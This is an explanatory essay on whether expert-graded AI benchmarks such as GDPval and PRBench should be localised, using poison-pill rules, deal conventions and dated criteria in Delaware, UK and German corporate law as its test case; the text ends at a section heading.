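# Should AI benchmarks be localised? Differences between countries in how experts judge AI work, with corporate law as the test case

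## How expert-graded benchmarks work and where national standards enter them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers and researchers use to compare AI systems. In the older kind, each question has one agreed answer and a computer checks the replies against a key. Professional work rarely has such a key, because a contract, a nursing care plan or a memo to a board can be good or bad in many ways. People who build benchmarks of such work therefore ask experts, such as lawyers, nurses or engineers, to write the tasks, decide what a good answer contains and grade the AI systems' answers.

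Expert graders learn their profession in a particular place. Lawyers in Delaware, London and Frankfurt work in different jurisdictions (territories or legal systems with their own binding rules), so one may give full marks to advice that another considers plainly wrong. This has led to a dispute over localisation, which means changing a benchmark's tasks, marking criteria or graders so that it is valid for a particular jurisdiction. Translation alone is not localisation, because a question about Delaware law is still about Delaware law when asked in German. Some people want one common benchmark for everybody, others want local experts to build separate ones, and a third group would adapt a shared benchmark for each country. Much of the disagreement is about how the grading works.

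### Comparing two pieces of work

One way to grade AI work is to show an expert two finished pieces side by side, hide who made which, and ask which is better. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, chose this method for GDPval, which it released in September 2025. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is meant to measure how well AI models do the kind of work that employers pay for, beginning with the US economy. It covers the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US gross domestic product in the second quarter of 2024. Within each sector, it includes the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay, except in retail, where it includes only four.

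To decide which occupations were mostly digital, the team used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks in each occupation. A language model labelled every task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. That left 44 occupations with combined earnings of about $3 trillion a year. Lawyers were among them, with total pay of about $137 billion, second in their sector to software developers.

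Professionals from each occupation then wrote tasks based on their own work and matched them to the O*NET task lists. Each GDPval task consists of a request, usually with reference files such as spreadsheets or contracts, and a deliverable, which is the work a human expert produced in response. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and OpenAI has published a "gold" subset of 220. At least three human reviewers checked each task, with an average of five.

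Experts from the same occupation saw the request, the files and the unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables. The main result is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the grader preferred the model's work to the human's, often with ties added. Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt each gold task three times and had three graders judge every attempt, giving nine verdicts per model on each task. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, a figure now more than a year old. The blinding was imperfect because the team did not change the models' style. A grader who noticed many em dashes, or a deliverable in which Grok named itself, could guess the author.

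A verdict of this kind is a preference, and it can reflect more than correctness. GDPval's graders also considered structure, style, format and appearance. They wrote down their reasons, which the team sorted with the help of a model. Factual errors turned up in 2.2% to 3.4% of samples, depending on the model being graded, and broken formatting in 2.6% to 8.2%. So if an English lawyer and a Texan lawyer choose different winners, a reader cannot tell from the ranking alone whether they disagree about the law or the layout.

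No later edition appears to have widened GDPval beyond the United States. In *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), OpenAI called the benchmark a first version and said it planned to add more occupations, industries and task types, but did not mention other countries. The version that Patwardhan and colleagues published at a machine-learning conference in 2026 keeps the same 44 occupations and US sectors. An independent rerun, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, gives the models a command line and a web browser and converts blind comparisons into chess-style Elo ratings, but it uses OpenAI's dataset. OpenAI was still using the benchmark in December 2026, when *The demand for frontier intelligence* related gains on GDPval to growth in business use of the company's models.

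### Marking against a rubric

The other common method does without a rival piece of work. Experts write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one task. Each criterion is a statement that is either true or false of the answer, with positive points for something wanted and negative points for an error. The grader goes down the list, and the score for the case is

score = points for the criteria met / maximum positive points

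In an invented example from corporate law, a company's directors ask whether it may pay a dividend, and they attach the accounts. Under the rubric, a memo earns 5 points for stating the correct legal test for a lawful dividend, 3 for applying that test to the accounts, and 2 for opening with a clear conclusion. It loses 4 for inventing a legal requirement. The maximum is 10, because the negative criterion does not add to it. A memo that states and applies the test but leaves its conclusion until page three scores 8/10, or 0.8. One that opens with its conclusion and states the test, but does not apply it to the accounts and invents a requirement, scores (5 + 2 − 4)/10, or 0.3.

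The first memo, unchanged, would score zero from a grader in a country with a different test for dividends. It would lose both the 5 points and the 3 points, because it applied a test that does not govern the company.

Some rubric benchmarks give no partial credit. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists one benchmark of questions about long documents as "all-pass" in its table of methods, meaning that an answer counts only if it meets every criterion. Harvey LAB-AA, a test built on 120 private tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, is stricter. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, three judges mark each deliverable criterion by criterion, and work that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, a significant claim that the model made up. Under such rules, an answer that is otherwise good everywhere can fail because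 of one criterion that holds in only one country, whereas under partial credit it would lose only a few points.

GDPval combines the two methods in its experimental automated grader, a language model that stands in for the expert. The grader receives a rubric along with the two deliverables before it picks a winner. Rubrics have one clear advantage for the question of localisation because when two graders give different scores, anyone can look up the criterion they disagreed on.

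### Measuring whether graders agree

A score is only as good as the graders behind it, so researchers have two of them mark the same work and compare the results. The obvious measure is the share of criteria on which they give the same verdict. It flatters them, though, because two people who tick boxes at random will also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

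kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each assess the same 100 criteria and each passes 70. Both pass the same 60 and both fail the same 20, so they agree on 80. If they had graded at random with the same pass rates, the probability of both passing a given criterion would be 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the probability of both failing it would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Chance agreement is therefore 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means that 80% agreement is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

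The correction matters most when nearly everything passes. If each grader passes 90 of the 100 criteria and they agree on 82, the agreement expected by chance is also 82, so kappa is zero. High raw agreement on an easy rubric may therefore be little better than chance.

Kappa in its basic form suits yes-or-no criteria better than rankings. GDPval's graders had three options (model better, human better, tie), and Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa less directly applicable because those options have an order. They scored full agreement as 1, a tie against a preference as 0.5 and opposite preferences as 0. The average between human experts was 0.71. Unlike kappa, this figure is not corrected for chance, so it is not directly comparable with a kappa from another study. Two graders choosing at random, with each option equally likely, would average about 0.56.

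High agreement within one group of graders means that they apply a standard consistently, but it cannot show whether that standard holds elsewhere. Two New York lawyers might reach a kappa of 0.9 while both marking to a standard that a Frankfurt lawyer would reject. Detecting that difference requires graders from outside the group's own country.

### Where a country's standards enter

The builders of a benchmark make many choices before a grader sees an answer, and any of these choices can introduce a national standard.

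National standards can enter a benchmark before anyone has written a task. GDPval weighted sectors by US output and occupations by US wages, and took its job categories from a US government database. Real estate brokers and real estate sales agents appear as two separate occupations, a division familiar from American state licensing. Lawyers appear as one, although England and Wales divides the profession into solicitors and barristers. The same procedure run on another country's accounts would probably give a different list. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, criticise the procedure for a reason unrelated to geography. They call it a mistake to build a general benchmark on shares of GDP or on the O*NET categories, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can use the strongest models profitably. Their benchmark keeps law and finance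 and drops government, real estate and insurance. Its choice of fields no longer depends on American output figures, but that does not determine which jurisdiction's law the legal tasks apply.

The facts and documents of a task also bring in national rules, though less obviously. *DAYJOB* (Surge AI, 2026), a benchmark of tax work, includes a task in which Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to complete its sale in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly worked out that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It failed to warn her that the break requires her to have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale, so she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. A good adviser would have mentioned that deadline, but it comes from US federal tax law. The dates and the dollar amount tie the task to the US as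 firmly as a heading naming the country would, and an adviser trained elsewhere would look for a different deadline or for none at all.

Experts next write the grading criteria, and the wording determines where the national standard enters. An expert can write "states that the seller must have lived in the home for two of the last five years", which puts American law into the rubric itself. The more general "identifies any deadline that affects the tax treatment" could be used in other countries, but graders would have to supply the law themselves. Grading would still depend on a national standard, which would be harder to inspect because the rubric doesn't state it.

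Weights can change a result even when panels agree on which criteria each answer meets. In the dividend memo example, suppose one model's memo states and applies the legal test but does not open with its conclusion, and scores 8 points. Another model's memo states the test and opens with its conclusion but does not apply the test to the accounts, and scores 7. If a panel in a second country gives the same yes or no on every criterion but values the opening conclusion at 3 points and the application at 2, the totals become 7 and 8, and the second model is now ahead.

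The choice of experts may matter most, because they supply everything above. GDPval's experts came predominantly from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and all had to be fluent in English. They needed at least four years in their occupation and averaged fourteen. The paper names some of their former employers, and the law firms among them (Kirkland & Ellis, Paul Weiss, White & Case) all began in the United States. OpenAI's team recruited most of its reviewers from the same pool, by promoting the task writers whose work it rated highest. This is a sensible way to keep quality up, but it means that a task or criterion that would puzzle a lawyer in Tokyo could pass five rounds of review because it didn't puzzle the reviewers.

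National standards can also enter through the automated grader. OpenAI built GDPval's grader on GPT-5 and gave it no internet access, so it judges a legal memo from the rubric, the files and whatever law it picked up in training. A specific rubric leaves the grader little to add, but if the rubric requires only "accurate advice", the grader has to decide what is accurate, and it may well apply the law of the country that dominates its training text. Patwardhan and colleagues documented a related bias. Their grader agreed less well with human experts on output from OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own writing.

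### Rules, conventions and taste

Graders differ for several reasons, only some of them national. A binding rule is one that a statute, regulation or court decision imposes, such as the legal test for a dividend or Anna's two years out of five. A memo that gets such a rule wrong is wrong in the jurisdiction where the rule applies, even if experts elsewhere would pass it.

Professional conventions are what competent practitioners in a place have come to expect of one another, such as how long a contract is, whether advice opens with the answer or works towards it, and how many reservations a careful adviser attaches. They are not legally binding, but a client or grader may still find a memo odd if it puts its conclusion last. Conventions can vary by country, but also by specialism or by whether the clients are international.

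Taste is a preference particular to a person or a firm. One partner may hate bullet points, and a firm may mark down work that departs from its house style, meaning its own habits of drafting, format and risk. Two lawyers in the same office can differ in this way, so a gap between one grader in Ohio and one in Osaka is not by itself evidence of a difference between the United States and Japan.

To separate these causes, researchers need several graders in each country. Differences in taste appear among graders in the same country and tend to average out as the panel grows. A national difference persists, because the graders in one country largely agree with each other and differ as a group from those in the other. Researchers can then mostly tell whether the difference reflects a rule or a convention by asking the graders for their authority. Graders can cite a section number or a case for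 a rule, but for a convention they will tend to answer that this is how people do it here.

Some cases are hard to classify. A grader who takes points off a memo for having too few warnings may be influenced by the country's liability law, the habits of its legal profession, the firm's insurer or their own nervous temperament, and may not know which.

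## What changes between jurisdictions in corporate law

Corporate law is a useful test of localisation because boards everywhere face many of the same questions, but legislators and judges in different jurisdictions have written down different answers.

Suppose a bidder has just announced an offer for a listed company. The directors think the price is too low and ask their lawyer whether they may adopt a poison pill without a shareholder vote. A poison pill, or rights plan, is triggered when someone builds up more than a set stake, often 10% to 20%, without the board's consent. Every other shareholder then has the right to buy new shares at a discount.

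The pill harms a bidder by diluting its stake. Suppose a company has 100 million shares at $10 each, and a bidder triggers the pill by acquiring 20 million. The other shareholders buy one new share at $5 for each of the 80 million they hold, which brings the total to 180 million and cuts the bidder's stake from 20% to about 11%. The $400 million they pay raises the company's value to $1.4 billion, or $7.78 a share, so the bidder loses about $44 million to the other shareholders. Few bidders will risk that, and most negotiate with the board or try to replace it.

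### The same question in Delaware, the UK and Germany

In Delaware, directors may adopt a poison pill themselves, but they may have to defend it in court. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts the board in charge of the business of every corporation organised under it. In *Moran v. Household International* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a pill that a board had adopted without a shareholder vote.

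The test for such defences comes from *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum*, decided earlier that year. The oil company Unocal tried to fend off its largest shareholder, T. Boone Pickens, by offering to buy back 50 million shares at $72 each, 57% above the market price, from everyone except Pickens and his partners. The court overturned a lower court's decision and allowed the exclusion, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Delaware High Court Hands Unocal Major Victory in Mesa Fight*. *Ascendance of the Delaware Supreme Court* (Thompson, 2025) discusses both rulings among the court's major decisions from the 1980s.

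Delaware judges normally leave business decisions to directors. Under *Unocal*, they review takeover defences more closely, because directors who resist a takeover may be protecting their own jobs. The board must show that it investigated in good faith and had reasonable grounds to see a threat to the company, and that its response was reasonable in relation to that threat. In 2021 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, blocked a poison pill at the pipeline company Williams that would have been triggered by a stake of only 5%. A good Delaware memo therefore concludes that a board may adopt a pill, but most of it covers the threat, the trigger and the record of the board's deliberations.

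A UK lawyer would say that a target's board cannot adopt a poison pill on its own to block a bid. UK takeovers are governed by the Takeover Code, written and enforced by a regulator called the Takeover Panel. Rule 21.1, whose current wording is in the Panel's *Restrictions on frustrating action and other matters* (2023), bars the board from taking any "restricted action" during a "relevant period" unless shareholders approve it in general meeting or the Panel consents. Restricted actions include issuing securities that carry a right to subscribe for shares, unless the issue is in the ordinary course of business, which a poison pill is very unlikely to be. The rule also bars any other action that may frustrate an offer.

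The principle behind the rule is that directors must not deny shareholders the chance to decide on a bid's merits. The rule is especially strict about new shares because even a small issue can increase the cash the bidder must find, and because a board could place new shares with investors who support it, according to the Takeover Panel's *Review of Rule 21 Restrictions on frustrating action* (2023). The Panel's *Rule 21 (Restrictions on Frustrating Action) and Other Matters* (2023) reports that it refused one respondent's request to exempt a minimal number of shares.

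The Panel will normally consent if the bidder agrees to the action, if holders of more than half the votes approve it in writing, or if it will take effect only once the offer has lapsed. None of these grounds helps directors who want to stop the bidder without consulting shareholders. To hold a shareholder vote, directors must get independent advice on the financial terms, consult the Panel about the meeting date and send shareholders a circular.

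The German answer for a Delaware-style pill is also no, but for a different reason. German public companies have a management board and a supervisory board that oversees it. Section 33 of the takeover act, the *Wertpapiererwerbs- und Übernahmegesetz*, bars the management board from actions that could prevent an offer from succeeding, from when the bidder publishes its decision to make the offer until the result is published. The management board may still do what a prudent manager would have done without a bid, look for a rival bidder, and take defensive steps that the supervisory board has approved. Shareholders can also authorise defences in advance, for up to 18 months, by a three-quarters majority.

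The supervisory board's approval under section 33 is not enough for a pill, because it does not give the management board powers it otherwise lacks. The general law of stock corporations requires shareholders to authorise new shares and subscription rights. It also requires the company to treat shareholders equally, which is difficult to reconcile with a plan designed to dilute one of them. The management board may still be able to use an existing authorisation to issue shares to a friendly investor. A company can also opt in its articles for a stricter regime, the "European" prohibition, which is listed separately as section 33a in the copy of the act in Norton Rose Fulbright's *Wertpapiererwerbs- und Übernahmegesetz*. A guide to German takeovers by the law firm Baker McKenzie has a chapter on opting in and out.

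Austria and Germany share a language, but Austrian law lacks Germany's exception for measures approved by the supervisory board. Under the Austrian takeover act, reproduced in JUSLINE's *§ 12 UEbG Verhinderungsverbot und Objektivitätsgebot*, the general meeting must approve each specific measure that could prevent the offer. The act specifically mentions issuing securities and exempts only the search for competing bids. A memo that correctly relied on the supervisory board's consent under German law would therefore be wrong under Austrian law.

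### What this does to a score

The following rubric is purely illustrative and comes from no real benchmark. It has three criteria:

- +9 for stating the correct rule on whether the board may adopt the pill without a vote
- +5 for sound advice on duties and process, such as acting in the company's interest, taking independent financial advice and recording the reasons
- −8 for advising a step that the governing law forbids

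A memo that states that the directors may adopt the pill themselves, subject to *Unocal*, and gives sound advice on how to do so scores 14/14 under Delaware criteria. Under UK criteria, the same memo loses the 9 points for the rule, keeps the 5 for process and receives the 8-point penalty, so it scores (5 − 8)/14, or −0.21.

Even the 5 points depend on how the UK expert words the criterion. If it requires the memo to mention consulting the Panel and sending a circular, the Delaware memo fails that criterion too, and its score drops to −8/14, or −0.57.

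The reverse error is much less severe. A memo correct for the UK, stating that the board needs a shareholder vote, would miss the 9 points in Delaware and score 5/14, or 0.36. Following it would not break the law, since a Delaware board is free to ask its shareholders. On a benchmark with one Delaware case and one UK case, a model that always gave the UK answer would therefore average 0.68, and one that always gave the Delaware answer would average 0.39. Neither model has shown any ability to tell the two places apart, but the first scores higher because needless caution loses fewer points under this rubric than an unlawful step. A Delaware expert might well object and add a negative criterion for needless caution, since a board that waits for an unnecessary vote could lose the company in the meantime.

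German graders might disagree among themselves about whether the UK memo earns the 9 points. Its conclusion on the pill is correct, but German law does not contain its rule that practically any share issue needs a vote or a regulator's consent once a bid is under way. The score depends on whether the criterion covers the conclusion or the rule behind it.

### Which place counts

None of these answers depended on where the person asking was. The rule on takeover defences usually depends on where the company is incorporated, meaning the legal system under which it was registered. Delaware's statute applies to every corporation organised under it, and allows the board to meet and keep offices outside the state. A question about a Delaware corporation's takeover defences can therefore need an answer under Delaware law even if the company is run from California and its shares are traded in New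 York.

The place of listing sometimes matters too. According to the Takeover Panel, since 3 February 2025 the Takeover Code has applied to companies that have their registered office in the UK, the Channel Islands or the Isle of Man and whose securities trade on a market there or did so within the past two years. The Code therefore does not cover a Delaware company listed in London, and it generally does not cover an English company listed only on Nasdaq, apart from a transitional arrangement that runs until 2 February 2027.

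Under section 1 of the German takeover act, reproduced in Haufe's *§§ 1*, German law governs the board's defensive actions even if a German company's voting shares trade only elsewhere in the European Economic Area. The rules on minimum price and offer procedure, however, can depend on where the shares trade. Mayer Brown's *How to Implement a Takeover in Germany* (2020) notes that the German versions of these rules also apply to foreign targets listed in Germany.

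| Company | Where its shares trade | Main rule on the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware corporation run from California | New York | *Unocal* |
| Delaware corporation | London | *Unocal* |
| English public company | London | Rule 21.1 |
| English public company, never listed in the UK | Nasdaq | UK company law without the Code, after any transition |
| German stock corporation | Frankfurt | Section 33, with German company law |
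| German stock corporation | Paris | The same, though French rules govern the price |

Having one benchmark per country would be awkward because jurisdictions in corporate law don't always match national borders. Company law in the United States is mostly state law, so an American benchmark would have to specify a state, such as Delaware, Nevada or Texas. The United Kingdom's Takeover Code, by contrast, also covers places outside the country. Dividing tasks by the user's location would be worse, because a lawyer in Frankfurt may ask in German about a Delaware subsidiary.

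For other legal questions, different facts determine which law applies. Employment rules often follow the place of work, and the parties to a contract can usually choose its governing law. A benchmark therefore needs to record which law governs each task and which facts determine it. A collection with separate country sets, such as Harvey's BigLaw Bench: Global, can do this within each set, but the country label alone isn't enough to determine the governing law when the company, the market and the user are in three different places.

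### When the law permits both answers

Much of a corporate lawyer's work involves choices that the law leaves open. One example is the share purchase agreement, the contract by which a buyer acquires a private company. American and European lawyers draft it differently, although in most respects either version would be valid in both places.

One difference is the use of the material adverse change clause, which lets the buyer withdraw if the business deteriorates badly between signing and completion, which may be weeks or months apart. American buyers expect this clause, but European sellers more often refuse it because they want to be certain that the deal will go through.

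Another difference is how the parties set the price. In the usual American method, they agree on a provisional price and adjust it after completion. If a price of $100 million assumes $10 million of working capital and the company turns out to have $8 million, the buyer pays $98 million. Many European deals use a locked box instead. The parties base the price on a past set of accounts, say those of 31 December, and do not adjust it later. The buyer takes the profits and losses from that date, and the seller promises not to take value out of the company before completion, for instance by paying itself a dividend.

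English and American contracts for the sale of a company also differ in how the seller discloses problems. The seller gives warranties, such as a statement that the company faces no lawsuits, and the buyer can claim compensation if one is untrue. English sellers commonly limit these warranties in a disclosure letter, which often treats everything fairly disclosed in the data room (the online folder of company documents) as known to the buyer. American sellers more often list exceptions in schedules attached to the contract. If a lawsuit is mentioned only in the data room, the buyer could therefore lose a claim over it under a typical English contract but not under a typical American one.

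Lawyers measure these habits with surveys of signed deals, notably the American Bar Association's for the United States and the law firm CMS's for Europe. The surveys consistently show that price adjustments appear in the large majority of American private deals, while European deals often use a locked box instead, and that material adverse change clauses are common in the American sample but unusual in the European one. The samples aren't matched, however, because the American studies draw on contracts that public companies have had to file, while CMS counts deals its own lawyers advised on. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the kinds of buyers and sellers in each sample rather than their countries.

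A rubric should treat these conventions differently from the rule on poison pills. A London lawyer may call an American-style draft "off-market" and deduct points, which is useful to know if the client is a London seller. But the draft is lawful, so an 8-point penalty would be far too harsh. Which side the client is on matters as much as the country, since a buyer's lawyer in London might welcome a material adverse change clause. If a criterion names the client and the expected market practice, graders can apply the convention without mistaking it for law.

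### House style

A firm's house style can easily be mistaken for a national difference, because a grader who has spent ten years at one firm may not know which of its habits are unique to that firm.

Law firms' publications differ in small ways, such as punctuation. American firms wrote notes to clients about Delaware's 2025 change to its rules on conflicts of interest, which the state's Supreme Court later upheld. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) sets off an aside with spaced short dashes, while Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity* (2025) uses long dashes without spaces. A grader who takes long dashes as a sign of machine writing, as some of GDPval's graders could have done, would suspect that a machine wrote Goodwin's note but not Cooley's.

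The openings differ more usefully. Cooley soon tells the reader which side won. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* begins with the procedure, describing two questions that a lower court had referred to the full Supreme Court. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) moves quickly to the practical consequence, that Delaware companies may rely on the new rules. There is only one note from each firm, so some of the differences may be due to the individual writers. Still, all four firms are American and were writing about the same law, and their notes would score differently on a rubric with points for "opens with the outcome for the client".

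Official drafters also have habits of style. The Delaware Code uses numerals so strictly that its section on conflicts contains the phrase "on the 1 hand", which many supervising partners would correct as a typing error. When the Takeover Panel revised Rule 21 and neighbouring rules in 2023, it also replaced "usually" with "normally" and "forbidding" with "prohibiting" in passages where the meaning seems unchanged. A model that copied the older wording into a memo would state the same rule in an outdated style.

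### Why a criterion needs a date

The Delaware change that those firms were explaining shows how a correct criterion can become outdated. It concerns deals between a company and its controlling shareholder, such as buying a business the shareholder owns. Minority shareholders may suspect that the company overpaid. Before the change, as Goodwin explains, courts generally applied "entire fairness", Delaware's most demanding standard of review, to any such deal that gave the controller a special benefit. Courts applied the lenient standard for ordinary business decisions only if both an independent committee of directors and a majority of the minority shareholders had approved the deal.

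Delaware enacted Senate Bill 21 on 25 March 2025. According to Cooley, the law is widely seen as an attempt to win back companies thinking of leaving the state. Most deals with a controller now need only one of the two approvals, but both are still required when the controller takes the company private and buys out the other shareholders. A committee must have at least two members, the power to negotiate and reject the deal, and knowledge of the material facts. A majority of its disinterested members must approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence.

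The court case that tested the law concerned an asset purchase that Clearway Energy completed with its majority shareholder in April 2024. According to the undisputed facts in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Chancery Court of Delaware Granted Certification of Questions of Law* (2025), a committee whose members the board considered independent had approved the purchase, but the shareholders had not voted on it. A shareholder sued on 6 May 2025, six weeks after the law changed.

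A lawyer advising on this deal in April 2024 should have warned that the committee's approval alone would not avoid entire fairness review. By May 2025, under the new statute, that approval was enough if the committee met the statute's conditions. A careful memo would still have included a warning about the law's constitutionality. *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* (2026) recounts that academic commentators had questioned during the debate whether the bill unconstitutionally limited the Court of Chancery's powers. On 27 February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*. According to Justia's *Delaware Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, it reasoned that the Court of Chancery could still hear such claims under a different standard, and that applying that standard to past deals took away no vested right. Any memo that still presents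 the constitutional question as open is out of date.

A task about Clearway's purchase needs the date of the lawsuit as well as the date of the deal, because the deal date alone doesn't identify the correct law. The new rules can apply to earlier transactions, but not to lawsuits already pending on 17 February 2025. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* also mentions this cut-off for boards hoping to have shareholders ratify an old deal. If Clearway's shareholder had sued in January 2025, the old test would have governed the purchase.

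The amendments don't change Delaware law on poison pills, because they expressly preserve the courts' power to review and block devices meant to deter or delay a change of control. An expert updating the benchmark would have to rewrite the criteria for conflicted deals but not those for takeover defences. A model that applied the new safe harbours to a poison pill would be wrong, even though its information was current.

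UK criteria also go out of date. Until 11 December 2023, Rule 21 restricted a board once the directors had reason to believe that a genuine offer might be imminent. The restriction now begins when a potential bidder approaches the board or the formal offer period starts, whichever comes first. If the directors have heard convincing rumours of a bid but nobody has contacted them and no offer period has begun, an answer that Rule 21 already applies could have been right in November 2023 but would be wrong now. Other changes don't affect this example. The main amendments that took effect in February 2026 dealt with share buybacks, companies with two classes of shares and disclosures when a company joins the market, according to JD Supra's *UK Public M&A Monthly Activity Update* (2026).

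The correct answer to a legal question can change on a date known in advance. An English public company run from London but listed only on Nasdaq may still be under the Takeover Code in December 2026, if the Code covered it before the change of February 2025. By 3 February 2027 the Code will no longer cover it, so the correct answer to a question about its poison pill will be different even if the company has not changed.

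Each legal criterion therefore needs an "as of" date, and someone has to recheck it when the law changes. This matters even more with an automated grader that cannot go online, such as GDPval's. If a criterion refers only to "the current rule", the grader may apply one that has since been replaced.

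## The case for one common benchmark

People who favour one common benchmark can accept that Delaware, the UK and Germany have different rules on poison pills and still argue that knowing the rule is a small part of the job. A lawyer in any of the three must first find out from the documents where the company is incorporated and whether anyone has announced a bid, then work out how far the pill would dilute the bidder and answer the question the directors asked. A model that misreads the documents will give bad advice in all three places.

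### Skills that lawyers share

The reasons models lose to human professionals give this argument some support. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' explanations on GDPval and found that experts most often preferred the human's work because the model had not fully followed its instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently failed to deliver files they had promised, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. A missing file would matter as much to a lawyer in Japan as to one in the United States. But the finding concerns models from 2025, and as models get better at following instructions, mistakes about local law may make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

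Some tasks need hardly any change between countries. *LEGEX Code, Scrapers, Inference and Evaluation Pipeline* applies a single table of 14 fields to civil judgments from 19 jurisdictions and compares AI systems' entries in each field with experts' entries.

The best evidence that legal skill carries over between countries comes from *LegalScope* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested 28 models, or versions of models, on 861 legal exam questions from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and China. It also gave them 276 prompts based on 56 real Chinese judgments, each asking the model to argue for or against the court's treatment of an issue. Scores on the American exam questions predicted scores on the Chinese cases about as well as scores on the Chinese exam questions did. The correlation with the case scores was 0.820 for the American exam and 0.788 for the Chinese one,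 where 1 would mean perfect prediction. If legal skill were mostly local, the Chinese exam should have been a much better predictor than the American one.

The difference between those two figures means little. With only 28 models, the 95% intervals run from 0.54 to 0.90 for the Chinese exam and from 0.56 to 0.93 for the American one. The American exam was also longer, with 603 questions against 94, which makes its average less noisy. When Han and colleagues compared rankings instead of scores, the Chinese exam did slightly better. It also did better than the English-language exams, by 0.868 to 0.820, in a supplementary check on a different set of case results.

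A further problem is that the 28 models range from very weak to very strong. Almost any two tests will correlate over such a range, because a model that can barely write a coherent paragraph does badly on both. In a smaller comparison of 14 models, removing the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, cut the correlation between the Chinese exam and the Chinese cases from 0.831 to 0.616. The automated grader's scores for individual case answers also correlated only weakly (0.312) with the judgements of two Chinese lawyers. The study therefore makes it likely that an American exam can be used to tell good legal models from bad ones for Chinese work, but it is much weaker evidence that the exam can be used to tell which of two good models is better.

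Examiners can also test shared skill by leaving real law out. Han and colleagues' American questions include 17 from California that are set in a fictional State of Columbia and must be answered from the authorities supplied with them. The models averaged 64.3 out of 100 on these, compared with 74.0 on all the American questions, but 17 questions are too few to show that invented law is harder. A common benchmark built this way would be fair to every country, but it would not test whether a model knows any country's law.

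### Stating the jurisdiction in the question

A common benchmark can also use real law from many places, if each question makes clear which place it is about. The largest public attempt at this is PRBench (Professional Reasoning Bench), which the data and evaluation company Scale AI released in November 2025. A group of 182 professionals wrote its 1,100 tasks, 600 in finance and 500 in law (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025). The lawyers all had an American law degree or a foreign equivalent. The finance experts had a master's degree, the CFA qualification for investment analysts, or at least six years of experience.

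The experts based their questions on what clients had asked them or what they had asked chatbots, and avoided exam-style questions. About 30% of the tasks are conversations in which the user adds facts or follows up. The expert who wrote each task also wrote a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria, weighted from −10 to +10, and a second expert reviewed and edited the work. The rubrics contain 19,356 criteria in all.

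Scale AI encouraged the prompt writers to hint at the jurisdiction where it mattered. Akyürek and colleagues explain that the hint makes it possible to test reasoning about a particular place's law and makes the criteria less subjective. It also helps to explain wrong answers, because if a question names the place, a model's use of another country's law can't be blamed on a wrong guess about the user's location. The prompts cover 114 countries and dependencies, and 47 states and territories within the US.

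In one published task, the words "In New Hampshire" determine most of the rubric. A lawyer writes that in New Hampshire a police officer searched a client's house without a warrant, and that the client, standing in his driveway, filmed the officer on his phone. The client now faces a felony wiretapping charge because the video has sound, and the lawyer asks for the best way to fight the charge before trial. An answer earns 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a decision of the federal appeals court that covers the state, 7 for saying that New Hampshire requires both parties to consent to a recording, and 5 for noting that its wiretapping statute differs from the one in neighbouring Massachusetts.

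A grader from Texas, or an automated one, could mark most of this without knowing any New Hampshire law. Scale AI required every criterion to contain all the information needed to apply it, so the grader only has to check whether the answer cites *Glik*. This removes much of the risk that graders will apply their own country's law. The person who wrote the criterion and whoever checked it do need to know New Hampshire law.

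### What the 114 countries amount to

Scale AI asked experts who had not written the task to check whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant. They agreed that it was in 93.9% of cases. That is high, but with an average of almost 18 criteria per task, it leaves about one disputed criterion in each. The reviewers judged criteria, not answers, and their approval doesn't show that an expert from another country would have written the same rubric or given the criteria the same weights.

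The 1,100 tasks average fewer than ten per country, and the 500 legal tasks would average fewer than five if they were spread over the same 114 countries. That is too few to support a separate score for a country such as Portugal or Kenya. An automatic classifier assigned the jurisdictions, so the counts are estimates, and they may be least reliable for tasks that involve several countries.

PRBench's experts wrote every user turn in English. An English question about German company law tests whether a model knows the rule, but a lawyer in Frankfurt would normally give the model German documents and expect a German memo, with terms that often have no exact English equivalent. PRBench is good evidence that a single benchmark can include law from many places, but it wasn't designed to measure how well a model works in any one of them, and a high overall score doesn't show that.

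### One scale for every model

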